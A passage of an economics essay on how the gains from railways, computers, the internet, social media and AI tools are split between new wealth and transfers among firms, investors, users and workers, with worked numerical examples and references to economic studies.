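Railway owners earned some of their money by offering a faster way to cross the continent than people had ever been able to buy. The journey took one to three months by stagecoach, but little more than a week by train after the first Pacific line opened in 1869. *The role of markets, governments, and new goods on transport improvements* (Duran, 2008) found that the railway could not match the prices of ships sailing around South America or Africa. It made money because customers would pay extra for speed and safety. This was new wealth, shared between the railway and its customers.

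Railways also gained from monopoly. A farmer with no river nearby and only one railway could otherwise ship only by wagon, which cost about 37 times as much per mile, so the railway could charge far more than its costs and still get the freight. The excess was a transfer from the farmer to the railway. High rates also caused a deadweight loss, because some goods were never shipped. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated that doubling every railway rate in 1890 would have cut national productivity by 8.7 percent. Railways had much less power on routes where they competed with other lines or with river transport, which helps explain how shippers could complain of extortion while the industry as a whole earned 3.5 percent.

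The federal government also gave railways more than 125 million acres of public land, about three quarters of it to five large systems. Native peoples had lived on much of that land, and none of these estimates includes what they lost. The land was a gift from the public to the companies, and it created wealth only to the extent that it caused railways to be built sooner, or at all. Economic historians disagree about how far it did. Fogel called the Union Pacific "premature", meaning that private investors would not have built it so soon without help. Duran compared the promoters' own forecasts with a model of their decision and concluded that they should have expected a profit, yet they asked for subsidies. Some historians have put the time gained at ten to fifteen years at most. If they are right, the public got ten to fifteen years of earlier service in return for the land, and the railways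 kept whatever it was worth beyond the amount needed to persuade them to build.

The land mattered less to the companies' profits than its size suggests. Mercer put the Central Pacific's return at 14.1 percent with the land and 12.9 percent without it. The land grants could also have benefited the railways' users. In the 1840s, the merchant Asa Whitney proposed funding a line to the Pacific by selling a strip of land 60 miles wide to settlers, then charging only enough to cover operation and repairs.

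Insider contracts transferred money most directly. The directors of the Union Pacific controlled a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and hired it to build their own railway at inflated prices. They collected the builder's profit whether or not the railway ever paid a dividend, and because they owned only part of the railway, its other investors and the government paid for much of that profit. The directors also gave shares in Crédit Mobilier to congressmen who supported larger subsidies. The company recorded costs of $50.7 million and a profit of $42.8 million, but it took much of its payment in the railway's shares and bonds and counted them at face value. At the lower prices that buyers would have paid for them, the profit was $11.9 million, or 23 percent of costs. The transfer was smaller than that, since an honest builder would also have needed some profit.

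### Bankruptcy, consolidation and regulation

According to Fortune (2026), American railways went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and construction reached nearly 5 percent of the country's output in the early 1870s. The first bust began in 1873, when the bank of Jay Cooke, a leading railway financier, collapsed. The investment firm Alhambra Partners estimates that about a quarter of all railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1873 and another quarter after the panic of 1893. People who had never bought a railway share also suffered. A guest interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson traced most of the period's slumps to the railways. The slump that started in 1873 lasted until 1879.

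A bankrupt railway usually kept running, because the track was already there and the trains still earned more than they cost to operate. Suppose a line cost $10 million to build, earns $400,000 a year after running costs and owes $480,000 a year in interest. It can't pay its lenders in full, so they sell it. If it sells for $4 million, the buyer earns a normal 10 percent, and the old investors lose $6 million because the line cost more to build than it was worth. But in a panic few people have cash, and someone who does may get the line for $2.5 million and earn 16 percent. The extra return is a transfer from the old investors to the new owner, and shippers see no difference.

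J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganized bankrupt railways, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of US track, as Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* recounts. Because they owned competing lines, such groups could end the price wars that had been ruining investors. This protected the railways from another bankruptcy but also let them charge customers more.

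Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, after years of complaints from farmers and small shippers. It required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts for favored customers and set up a federal commission to enforce the rules. In 1904, the Supreme Court broke up a company that Morgan and others had formed to control competing lines in the Northwest. The commission gained the power to set maximum rates only in 1906, after most of the consolidation had taken place.

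### Would an AI bust strengthen the largest firms?

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a railway-style bust in AI could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He had earlier warned that three companies controlled two thirds of AI computing power, a share that seven railway groups reached only after two major panics (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025).

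The railway record supports part of Wheeler's argument, since failed companies sold cheaply and control became concentrated. But size did not protect the railways. The Union Pacific, the Northern Pacific and the Santa Fe, among the largest in the country, all went bankrupt in 1893. The winners were financiers with cash and credit. Wheeler's prediction therefore depends on whether the largest AI firms would still have money to spend after a bust.

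Until recently, the largest technology firms looked likely to gain from a bust in AI investment. Fortune reports that companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had funded much of that investment from their profits, whereas start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money from outsiders. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* likewise argues that the biggest technology firms can bear years of losses and are best placed to gain in the end. In a bust, firms that paid from profits could buy from those that relied on new investors and had to sell. This advantage weakens as the large firms borrow more to build data centers.

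Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares AI with the fiber-optic bust that followed the 1990s boom and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could also buy the cheap assets. Both forecasts could come true in the same bust, because a utility would want buildings and power connections, which last for decades, while a dominant AI firm would want a rival's researchers, customers and models. A buyer of AI chips would get less lasting value than Morgan did. Mercer put the life of a railway's track at about 10 years, its equipment at 20 and its structures at 50, and an AI chip loses most of its value much sooner.

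Owning the surviving AI companies would not necessarily bring a railway's power over prices, either. A farmer beside a single line could not build another, but a business that dislikes an AI company's prices may be able to switch to an open-weight model. Princeton CITP suggests that such models could outlast the investors who paid for them, as the track of bankrupt railways did. It still expects the benefits of AI to spread less widely than those of earlier infrastructure, whether the big firms stay profitable or buy up the rest after a bust.

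Regulators could reduce the danger Wheeler describes without preventing a bust or rescuing shareholders. Any competent owner could keep a bankrupt company's trains or data centers running. When several buyers are willing to take over a failed company, a rule favoring those that don't already compete with it would keep its assets in use and the market less concentrated, though its creditors would receive somewhat less.

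## Who gained from computers and the early internet

The gains from computers came slowly. A bank that bought one in 1965 gained little until it had hired programmers and reorganized its paperwork around the machine, whereas a farmer near a new railway gained simply by shipping the same wheat at a lower price. Most of the gains from computers went to people who neither made them nor owned shares in the companies that did.

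### Why the gains depend on users

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in a 1995 paper, *General Purpose Technologies*. Each improvement in such a technology makes invention more rewarding in the industries that use it. Cheaper chips, for example, made it worthwhile to invent cash machines and digital hearing aids.

This creates an incentive problem, because the maker and the user each have to invest and each benefits from what the other spends. Suppose a chip maker could spend $50 million on a better chip and a bank could spend $50 million on software to use it. Neither investment is worth anything alone, but together they produce $120 million of value, a net gain of $20 million. If they split the value evenly, each earns $10 million and both go ahead. If the bank expects the chip maker to charge enough to take $80 million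 of the value, the bank would get back only $40 million on its $50 million investment, so it doesn't write the software and the whole gain is lost. A contract signed in advance could solve this, but a chip maker can't sign one with thousands of future customers whose uses nobody has thought of yet. A maker that keeps a large share of the gains can therefore make the total gain smaller.

The users' investments also take years. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg modeled growth as a series of cycles, each set off by a new general-purpose technology. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while users make the necessary investments, and grow fast only afterwards. Accounting exaggerates the early weakness. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2019), point out that these investments are intangible and often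 unmeasured. A bank that retrains its clerks pays for the training now, but its accounts show no new asset, so for a while it appears to use more labor to do the same work.

### What mainframes were worth to banks

The gain from computers is hard to measure in banking and insurance because there is no good measure of those industries' output. *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance* (Bresnahan, 1986) instead estimates the gain from how much computing financial firms bought as its price fell. The most a buyer will pay for one more unit is what that unit is worth to them, so the demand curve can be used to estimate the gain without measuring output.

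Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that banks buy 100 units of computing a year at $10,000 each, and that the price later falls to $1,000 and they buy 1,000 units. They spend $1 million a year in both cases. They save at least $900,000, because the 100 units they would have bought anyway now cost $9,000 less apiece. They gain at most $9 million, which would be the figure if all 1,000 units were worth the old price to them. If they would also have spent $1 million at every price in between, the gain is the area beside the demand curve:

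gain = ∫ ($1,000,000 ÷ p) dp, from p = $1,000 to p = $10,000 = $1,000,000 × ln 10 ≈ $2.3 million

The banks spend $1 million a year and are $2.3 million a year better off than at the old price. None of that $2.3 million appears in the computer maker's revenue. Bresnahan concluded that the real gain in financial services was very large and that computer manufacturers did not capture it.

Much of the gain probably did not stay with the banks either. Banks want computers because their customers want cheap, quick service, and if banks compete, the customers end up with most of the savings. The demand curve for computers still measures the total gain, including the customers' share.

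The method's estimate is too high to the extent that firms bought computers to take business from one another, a problem known as business stealing. A bank might pay $1 million for a system that only lures customers from a rival bank. That purchase raises the demand for computers as much as a useful one does, although society gains nothing from it. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, which applied the demand-curve approach to official American data, likewise assumes that what buyers are willing to pay reflects what computers are worth.

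### Productivity without profit

*Productivity without Profit* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1996) used data on the computer spending of 370 large firms to study whether computers helped firms produce more from the same inputs, whether consumers gained, and whether the firms earned more than a normal profit. It used a separate method for each question and found higher productivity and substantial value for consumers, but no unusual profits for the firms.

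Competition among the businesses that bought computers explains how all three results can be true. Suppose two banks each earn $10 million a year. If only one computerizes, it becomes cheaper and faster and earns $14 million, while the other's profit falls to $7 million. If both computerize, they cut their fees to keep their customers, so each earns $10 million again and the customers get the gain. Each bank is still right to buy the computers, because it would earn $3 million a year less if only its rival had them.

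The profit result alone would also fit with firms having wasted money on computers that did nothing. The productivity result is evidence against that, but it is weaker than it looks. Well-run firms may both produce more and buy more computers, which would make the computers seem more productive than they were.

The gains became visible in national statistics in the late 1990s. John Fernald and Bing Wang found that producers of information technology accounted for over half of American productivity growth in those years, although they made up only 5 percent of the economy, according to Quartz's *Computers aren't making us better workers like they used to*. This was partly because competition pushed chip makers to release new chips faster. The gains were real, but the surge faded in the years just before the 2007–2009 recession, so anyone who had expected the late-1990s pace to continue would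 have overestimated later gains.

### The firms that lost before the winners were listed

American shareholders lost $525 billion in 1973 and 1974, or 43 percent of the value of their shares, according to the Brookings Institution's *The Stock Market and the Economy* (1975). Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and affordable personal computers followed within two years. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argued that the two events were connected because investors saw that computers would transform business and that the large firms of the day were not ready for them. The old firms' shares fell years before new firms replaced them because share prices reflect expected future profits.

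Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the value of the American stock market fell from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974. It stayed near that level for ten years, then climbed to 132 percent by 1996. Companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Most of the rest came from firms that had been tiny, private or nonexistent during the crash, such as Microsoft, which went public in 1986. Trehan (2000), in *Evaluating the Stock Market*, adds that the firms of 1972 lost about half their value relative to GDP and never fully recovered.

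The usual explanation for the crash is the jump in oil prices in 1973. Jovanovic doubted this because shares in oil-intensive industries fell no more than others, while shares in industries that relied heavily on information technology fell the most. Households also kept spending even though their shares had collapsed, as they might if they expected to be richer in the future.

But investors in 1974 had other reasons to be pessimistic. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q* (Peralta-Alva, 2005) models an economy in which good news about computers is the only shock. The model can reproduce the full fall in share prices, but the same news also produces a strong boom at a time when the actual economy stagnated. The version published in 2007 adds the sharp slowdown in productivity growth that began in the mid-1970s, and it fits the main trends.

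He later showed how much a slowdown can do on its own, in the St. Louis Fed's *New Technology May Cause Stock Volatility* (2012). A firm pays a dividend of $100, which investors expect to grow by 3 percent a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent:

value = 1.05 × $100 ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $5,250

If they come to expect growth of 1.5 percent instead, the value drops 43 percent, to $3,000, before the dividend has changed. Bad news about the old economy, rather than computers, therefore probably caused some of the crash.

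This history makes it hard to tell how much of a rise in the stock market is new wealth. The market's value rose by 87 percent of GDP from 1974 to 1996, but by only 19 percent of GDP from 1968 to 1996, because much of the climb after 1974 replaced what the older firms had lost. Subtracting all of that loss from the newcomers' value would be wrong, though, since they did not cause the productivity slowdown. New listings also distort the count. When Microsoft went public, its entire value was added to the stock market's, although it had been selling software since the 1970s.

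### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 78 percent from its peak of 5,049 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002, wiping out about $5 trillion of market value. Nordhaus's estimate of the share of gains that innovators keep suggests that the peak prices made sense only if technology companies could keep several times their historical share.

The earlier rise need not have come entirely from hopes about technology. Trehan describes a calculation by the economists John Heaton and Deborah Lucas of what could justify American share prices in 1998. Over the previous century, earnings had grown by 1.4 percent a year and shares had returned 7.3 percent. The 1998 prices made sense if growth had risen to 2.4 percent and investors would accept a return of 6.6 percent. By the formula Peralta-Alva used, those two changes together raise a share's value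 by about 40 percent. The lower return alone raises it by 13 percent, which isn't new wealth from technology because the company earns no more than before.

Some internet companies gave their investors' money to their customers. Pets.com sold pet supplies for less than it paid for them, went public in February 2000 and closed that November. Its discounts transferred money from shareholders to shoppers, while its advertising was a cost that produced little.

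A few of the surviving companies did very well. In June 2000, Jovanovic compared internet companies with those that went public in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading. Despite the crash of 1929, the 1920s companies were worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998. That was almost as much as the companies listed in the 1970s, in which investors had put nearly four times as much money. He expected the gains from internet companies that survived to exceed the losses from those that failed. Amazon's shares lost over 90 percent of their value between 1999 and 2001, but the company was later worth more than $2 trillion. People who sold in 2001 missed that gain, so a group of companies can repay its investors overall while many of them lose most of their money.

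### The fiber that outlived its owners

Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Many people in the industry believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Meanwhile, engineers learned to send many colors of light down the same strand, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned.

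The result was a glut. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables and was once worth more than $40 billion on the stock market, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and the telephone company WorldCom followed in July. That August, two Asian investors agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5 percent of a reorganized Global Crossing, valuing all its shares at about $407 million.

The price of using fiber fell further than the price of using track had after the railway bankruptcies. Once the cable is in the ground, carrying more data costs very little, and several companies had built along the same routes. A new owner who had bought a network for a few cents on the dollar could charge low prices and still make money, and its competitors had to follow. By 2005, the year YouTube launched, Google was hiring people to negotiate for unused fiber, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Video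 services send enormous amounts of data, and they would have been much harder to offer free or for a few dollars a month at the prices the original investors had expected.

As with the railways, the overbuilding was good for society only if users gained more than the investors lost. For a second cable on the same route, only the gains that the first could not have supplied count. Laying extra strands in a trench that was already open cost little, so those gains could easily justify it, but digging a second trench beside the first was more often a waste.

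### A boom and crash without foolish investors

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, showed that stock prices could rise and then fall much as they do in technology booms even if everyone were rational. People usually explain these episodes by saying investors got carried away.

Part of their argument, from earlier work, is that uncertainty about growth makes a company more valuable. A firm whose profits will certainly grow by 10 percent a year will earn 2.6 times as much after ten years. A firm with an even chance of growing by 20 percent a year or not at all will earn either 6.2 times as much or the same, an average of 3.6 times. Both firms have the same average growth rate, but the uncertain firm's expected profit is nearly 40 percent higher because compounding raises profit more in the good case than zero growth lowers it in the bad case.

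The 2009 model adds the economy's decision about whether to adopt the technology. Nobody knows at first how much it will raise productivity, so a few small firms try it out while everyone watches. The whole economy converts only if the expected rise in productivity growth passes a threshold:

threshold = −ln(1 − κ) ÷ A + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ²

Here κ is the share of capital lost in converting to the new technology, γ measures how much people dislike risk, σ is the remaining uncertainty about the technology, and A is roughly the number of years for which the economy will use it. If κ is 10 percent, γ is 4, A is 18 and σ is 2 percentage points, people convert only if they expect the technology to add at least 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. If experience cuts σ to 1 point, the minimum falls to 0.9 points. So as people learn, they become more likely to adopt a promising technology even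 if their best guess about it doesn't change.

The spread of a new technology affects share prices in two ways. Good news about the technology raises expected profits, which pushes prices up. But wider use also makes the shares riskier. While the technology plays a small part in the economy, its failure would hardly affect the rest of an investor's wealth. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, failure would reduce that wealth too, so investors hold the shares only if they are priced low enough to offer a higher return. Suppose a firm's expected yearly profit rises from $5 million to $8 million while investors want an 8 percent return. Its value rises from $62.5 million to $100 million. If expected profit then reaches $9 million but investors now want 14 percent, the firm's value falls by more than a third, to about $64 million.

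Investors in the model never expect this fall. They earn a fair return on average across all new technologies, including those that come to nothing, such as airships. Historians, however, study the technologies that succeeded, for which the final rise in risk was bound to happen. Buyers at the peak lose money to the sellers, but they made a reasonable bet.

Several of the patterns Pástor and Veronesi expected appeared in the internet years. The Nasdaq rose and fell much more than the New York exchanges, and both hit bottom in 2002. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's tendency to move with the wider market doubled and its volatility tripled. American productivity growth sped up after 2002. Pástor and Veronesi found similar signs around 1857, when railway shares fell further than others just as railways began to spread west of the Mississippi.

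Profits fit the risk explanation less well. If higher risk had brought prices down, profit forecasts should have kept rising as shares fell, but the profitability of Nasdaq companies dropped sharply during the crash. Disappointment with profits explains this more easily. Trehan describes a theory by the economist Joseph Zeira that allows for such disappointment. In it, investors see profits growing but can't know when the growth will stop, and they mark prices down abruptly when it does. The theory also fits the fact that prices after a crash often stay above their pre-boom level.

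Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied Pástor and Veronesi's work to AI and concluded that the prices of AI shares will fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Shareholders need not lose money if earnings grow fast enough. If share prices do fall, profit forecasts that keep rising would point to risk as the cause, while forecasts that fall along with the shares would suggest that investors had expected too much.

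## Social media and job applications, where gains can cancel out

Cheap capacity left over from the telecom bust helped companies offer video and social networks free or nearly free. When economists ask people what free online services are worth to them, the answers are very large. But some of the benefit each user reports exists only because other people use the service, and some comes at those people's expense, so adding up the answers can give the wrong total.

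### What people would want to be paid

National output counts what people spend, so a free service adds little to it beyond the advertising. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, measured the value to users by offering them money to go without. They gave each person in a representative sample of American Facebook users one choice, to keep Facebook or to give it up for a month in return for a set sum, which ranged from $1 to $1,000 across the sample. They carried out the choice for one respondent in every 200, and paid those who had chosen the money after checking that they had stayed off Facebook, so respondents had good reason to answer honestly.

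The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, but the samples were too small to show that the value had fallen. Students in a European laboratory wanted a median of €536 to go a month without the messaging service WhatsApp and €0 to give up Twitter.

The economists also collected nearly 65,000 answers to hypothetical questions about giving up a whole category of service for a year. In 2017 the median respondent wanted $17,530 to give up search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps, $1,173 for video and $322 for social media. People who subscribed to video services paid perhaps $120 to $240 a year for them, so their consumer surplus was several times their spending. Economists have since asked users of AI chatbots similar questions.

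The hypothetical figures are rough. Facebook alone, at $38 a month, comes to about $450 a year, more than the $322 for all social media together, partly because the first figure covers only Facebook users and the second covers internet users in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the search engine figure, $17,530, is so high because many people need search engines for their jobs. But a worker who lost them while colleagues kept them would fall behind, whereas if everyone lost them, employers would have to expect less of everyone. Some of the $17,530 may therefore reflect the disadvantage of losing search engines when others still have them.

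### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether giving up Facebook makes people worse off. They randomly assigned some users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time seeing family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views, and reported modestly higher wellbeing.

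After the four weeks, the people who had left Facebook used it less than before and valued it less. They may have discovered that they had overrated it, or they may have lost the habit. Either way, as Allcott and colleagues point out, the monetary value people put on a service while using it may overstate what they would lose without it. But the participants left while most of their friends stayed, so the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone left together.

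### When users would pay for everyone to leave

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 to value a four-week break from TikTok or Instagram under three conditions, with real money at stake. In the first, the student would leave alone. In the second, the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at the university to leave for pay. In the third, all participating students would leave, including the one answering.

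| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student, after others were asked to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The answers to the first and last questions are consistent with each other, because they compare using the app with two different alternatives. For a free app,

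value of using it = wellbeing on the app − wellbeing off it while others stay on

value of its existence = wellbeing on the app − wellbeing if nobody used it

The average user is $24 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. Leaving alone would make them another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so each user is better off staying as long as the others do. On a campus with 100 such users, adding up the $55 answers to the first question gives a consumer surplus of $5,500, even though the students are together $2,400 worse off than if TikTok did not exist.

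Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), explains how such a product can attract users in the first place. The earliest users join because they like it. Each new user makes staying away a little lonelier, until people join who would rather the app had never existed. Among users who wished the app didn't exist, 76 percent of those on Instagram and 40 percent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. People who don't use the apps have even more to gain from a shutdown. Of the non-users in the experiment, 83 percent would have paid to have TikTok deactivated, and 56 percent would have paid to have Instagram deactivated.

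Users were split in ways the averages don't show. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, so a large minority of TikTok users and a small majority of Instagram users did not feel trapped. The students may also have wanted a four-week break more than a permanent end, since only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and college students are not typical users. On the other hand, students thought the Instagram shutdown had only a 45 percent chance of going ahead, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less.

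The same experiment with map apps gave a large positive value for their existence, so dislike of technology companies or phones in general can't explain the results. Drivers who use map apps do little harm to those who don't. The traps are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the $322 estimate for social media than the $3,648 estimate for maps.

People who leave an app together can also meet again on another one. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps much more if a ban removed all American users from TikTok at once than if they were the only one to leave. A valuation based on one person leaving overstates what the whole group would lose.

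A firm can also profit from a trap, because when its product is hard to avoid, it can attract customers by making life worse for non-users as well as by improving the product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which display messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. If teenagers buy iPhones to escape the stigma of the green bubble, Apple's sales and market value rise without any improvement in the phone.

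### Knowing something before everyone else

In contests for a fixed prize, what something is worth to one person can also differ from what it is worth to everyone together. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows this with an economy in which people can trade corn but not grow more of it. Each person will have 200 units next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad, and people can trade claims on either outcome in advance. Suppose one person secretly learns that conditions will be good. She sells her claim to the 80 bad-year units, which only she knows is worthless, and uses the money to buy claims to another 133 good-year units. She ends up with 333 units, and everyone else has 133 fewer in total.

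If everyone hears the news at the same time, the price of bad-year claims drops to zero before anyone can sell. Each person then eats the 200 units they would have had anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community should pay nothing for information that would make any one member rich.

The conclusion changes when people can produce as well as trade. Hirshleifer next let each person invest a unit of corn to get more next year in either the good outcome or the bad one. If everyone knows conditions will be good, they all invest for that outcome and the community has more to eat. If only one person knows, he gains more by making the same investment as his uninformed neighbors and selling them the result, which he knows is worthless, at the old price. His private knowledge makes him rich without changing production, unless he profits by spreading the news.

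Economists usually argue that spillovers lead firms to do too little research. Hirshleifer identified a reason they might do too much. He imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces $5 worth of useful knowledge about which horse is fastest. If several owners each expect to win $90 in bets, they will share the cost of the race, and society loses $95.

He also applied the argument to inventors. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years and much money trying to enforce his patent, with little success. But he had known before anyone else that cotton land would become more valuable, and he could have bought some. Such gains come from people who sell too early, so they are a transfer even when the invention creates wealth. Hirshleifer did not conclude that patents are unnecessary, because an inventor may lack the money to speculate and can't be sure how prices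 will move. Jaffe and Rubinstein agreed with him that producing new information has no social value in his trading economy, but argued that spreading information some people already have is socially valuable.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

Share trading has a modern version of the horse race. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain on others for an instant. The fastest trader buys at the old price, and the slower party, who was trying to cancel the offer, loses. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures how often this happens. It uses messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange because these include failed attempts, whereas ordinary trading records include only the winners. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes the sample as 2.2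 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015.

A typical share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies had about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. The average race was worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the total came to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. They compared it to a tax of half a basis point on trading, which is 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They also estimated that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of being able to buy or sell shares quickly by 17 percent.

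Firms compete for the $5 billion, and whatever they spend to win it is wasted. Suppose they spend $3 billion a year on faster equipment. They then earn a net $2 billion, the traders on the losing side pay $5 billion, and society is $3 billion poorer. Faster share prices can help direct investment to better companies, but no company builds a factory because news arrived a few millionths of a second sooner. The estimate covers only these races, not the other effects of fast trading, some of which may help ordinary investors. Economists haven't settled what to do about cheaper information in markets more generally. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe proposals ranging from subsidies for acquiring information to taxes on trading, and note that the welfare effects of these proposals remain largely unexplored.

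### Job applications written by AI

A carefully written application letter helps employers identify skilled and interested workers, because those workers find such letters easier to write. The economist Michael Spence set out this theory of signaling in 1973. AI models can now write a tailored letter in seconds. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies what happened to the signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them.

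The researchers examined about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between 2021 and mid-2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. An AI model scored how well each application fitted the job post, giving most weight to whether the applicant had clearly read the post. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting their bid by $26, when bids averaged about $150. Employers were willing to pay more for tailored applications, but hardly any more for good writing in general. Tailored applications took longer to write, and freelancers who spent that time were more likely to do the job well.

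By 2024 the same difference in score was worth only about $15. Scores had risen, but they no longer predicted who would complete the job successfully. Among applications that freelancers wrote with the website's own AI tool, those that took the least time scored highest.

Applications per job rose from 29 to 63 while employers filled about the same share of jobs, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed. AI cut the average freelancer's time per application from 1.5 minutes to 1.1. Multiplying applications per job by time per application gives roughly 43 minutes of freelancers' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes afterwards. This calculation is crude because the website's data give usable times for only about 70 percent of applications, and because some of the extra applicants might have come without AI.

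Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if applications revealed nothing. Employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able freelancers tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they get fewer jobs when employers can judge mainly by price. Wages would fall 5 percent. Freelancers' surplus would fall 4 percent, even counting the time they save on writing, and employers would gain less than 1 percent because cheaper labor makes up for worse hires. Total surplus would fall 1 percent.

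The simulation describes an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave tailored applications some weight. It also holds everything else fixed, including the jobs that AI might take over and the help AI gives freelancers with the work itself.

### If everyone had the tool

These cases suggest testing whether a new tool increases the total people share or only changes who gets it. One way to tell is to ask whether a user's gain would last if everyone else had the tool too.

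Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, each worth $1,000 to whoever gets it. Each applicant has a 10 percent chance, worth $100. An AI tool that writes applications costs $20 and raises one applicant's chance to 15 percent, so the first buyer comes out $30 ahead. Once all 100 have bought it, each is back at 10 percent and has paid $20, and the AI company has collected $2,000. Unless the tool saves each applicant at least $20 worth of time, they are all worse off, and anyone who stops paying will have a lower chance than the others. Employers get applications they can no longer trust, whereas bank customers got lower fees when rival banks all bought computers.

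Suppose the 10 employers each pay $200 to use AI to write clearer job descriptions. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing meant to persuade from writing meant to inform, and suggest this use as a contrast, though they did not test it. A clear description helps suitable people find the job, and one employer's clear description doesn't make another's less useful. If better matches make each hire worth $500 more, the employers gain $5,000 and keep $3,000 after paying for the tool. The AI company collects $2,000, the same as when it sold the tool to the applicants.

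AI-assisted writing can improve the job market overall or produce gains that cancel out. Where jobs are easy to find, Galdin and Silbert expect that applicants could use AI to explain what kind of work suits them, which would improve matches. But employers short of staff could use it to make a dull job sound exciting, and would then compete for the same workers with descriptions nobody believed.

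## Why American share prices rose after 1989

*How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how much of the rise in the whole American stock market came from new wealth. Between 1989 and 2017, the value of American corporate shares per person, after inflation, grew by 7.2 percent a year, enough to multiply it about seven and a half times. The paper attributes 25 percent of the increase to economic growth, 40 percent to shareholders receiving a larger share of what companies produce, mainly at the expense of workers' pay, and the rest to changes in what investors would pay for a given stream of profits.

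### Four reasons for shares to rise

Suppose that all companies together produce $100 of output a year. They earn $10 after wages, taxes and interest, reinvest $4 and pay $6 to shareholders. Investors want a return of 8 percent, made up of 3 percent for a safe loan and 5 percent for bearing risk, and they expect payouts to grow by 2 percent a year. The shares are then worth

$6 ÷ (0.03 + 0.05 − 0.02) = $100

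This value can rise for any of four reasons:

| Change | New value of the shares |
|---|---|
| Output grows by half, and profits with it | $150 |
| Profits rise from $10 to $12 of each $100 of output | $133 |
| The safe interest rate falls from 3 to 2.5 percent | $109 |
| The reward investors want for risk falls from 5 to 4.5 percent | $109 |

In the second row, profits rise by a fifth but the value rises by a third, because companies still reinvest $4 and the payout goes from $6 to $8. The model by Greenwald and colleagues works the same way, with companies reinvesting a fixed fraction of output. A modest shift of income toward owners can therefore have a large effect on share prices.

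The changes in the last two rows add nothing to what companies produce. A shareholder who lives on the dividends still gets $6 a year, while one who sells gains $9 because the buyer pays $9 more for the same income. Lower interest rates and a lower reward for risk mostly benefit people who already own shares, at the expense of people who have yet to buy them. This is also a transfer, but workers lose only if they are still buying shares for retirement.

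### How the model tells them apart

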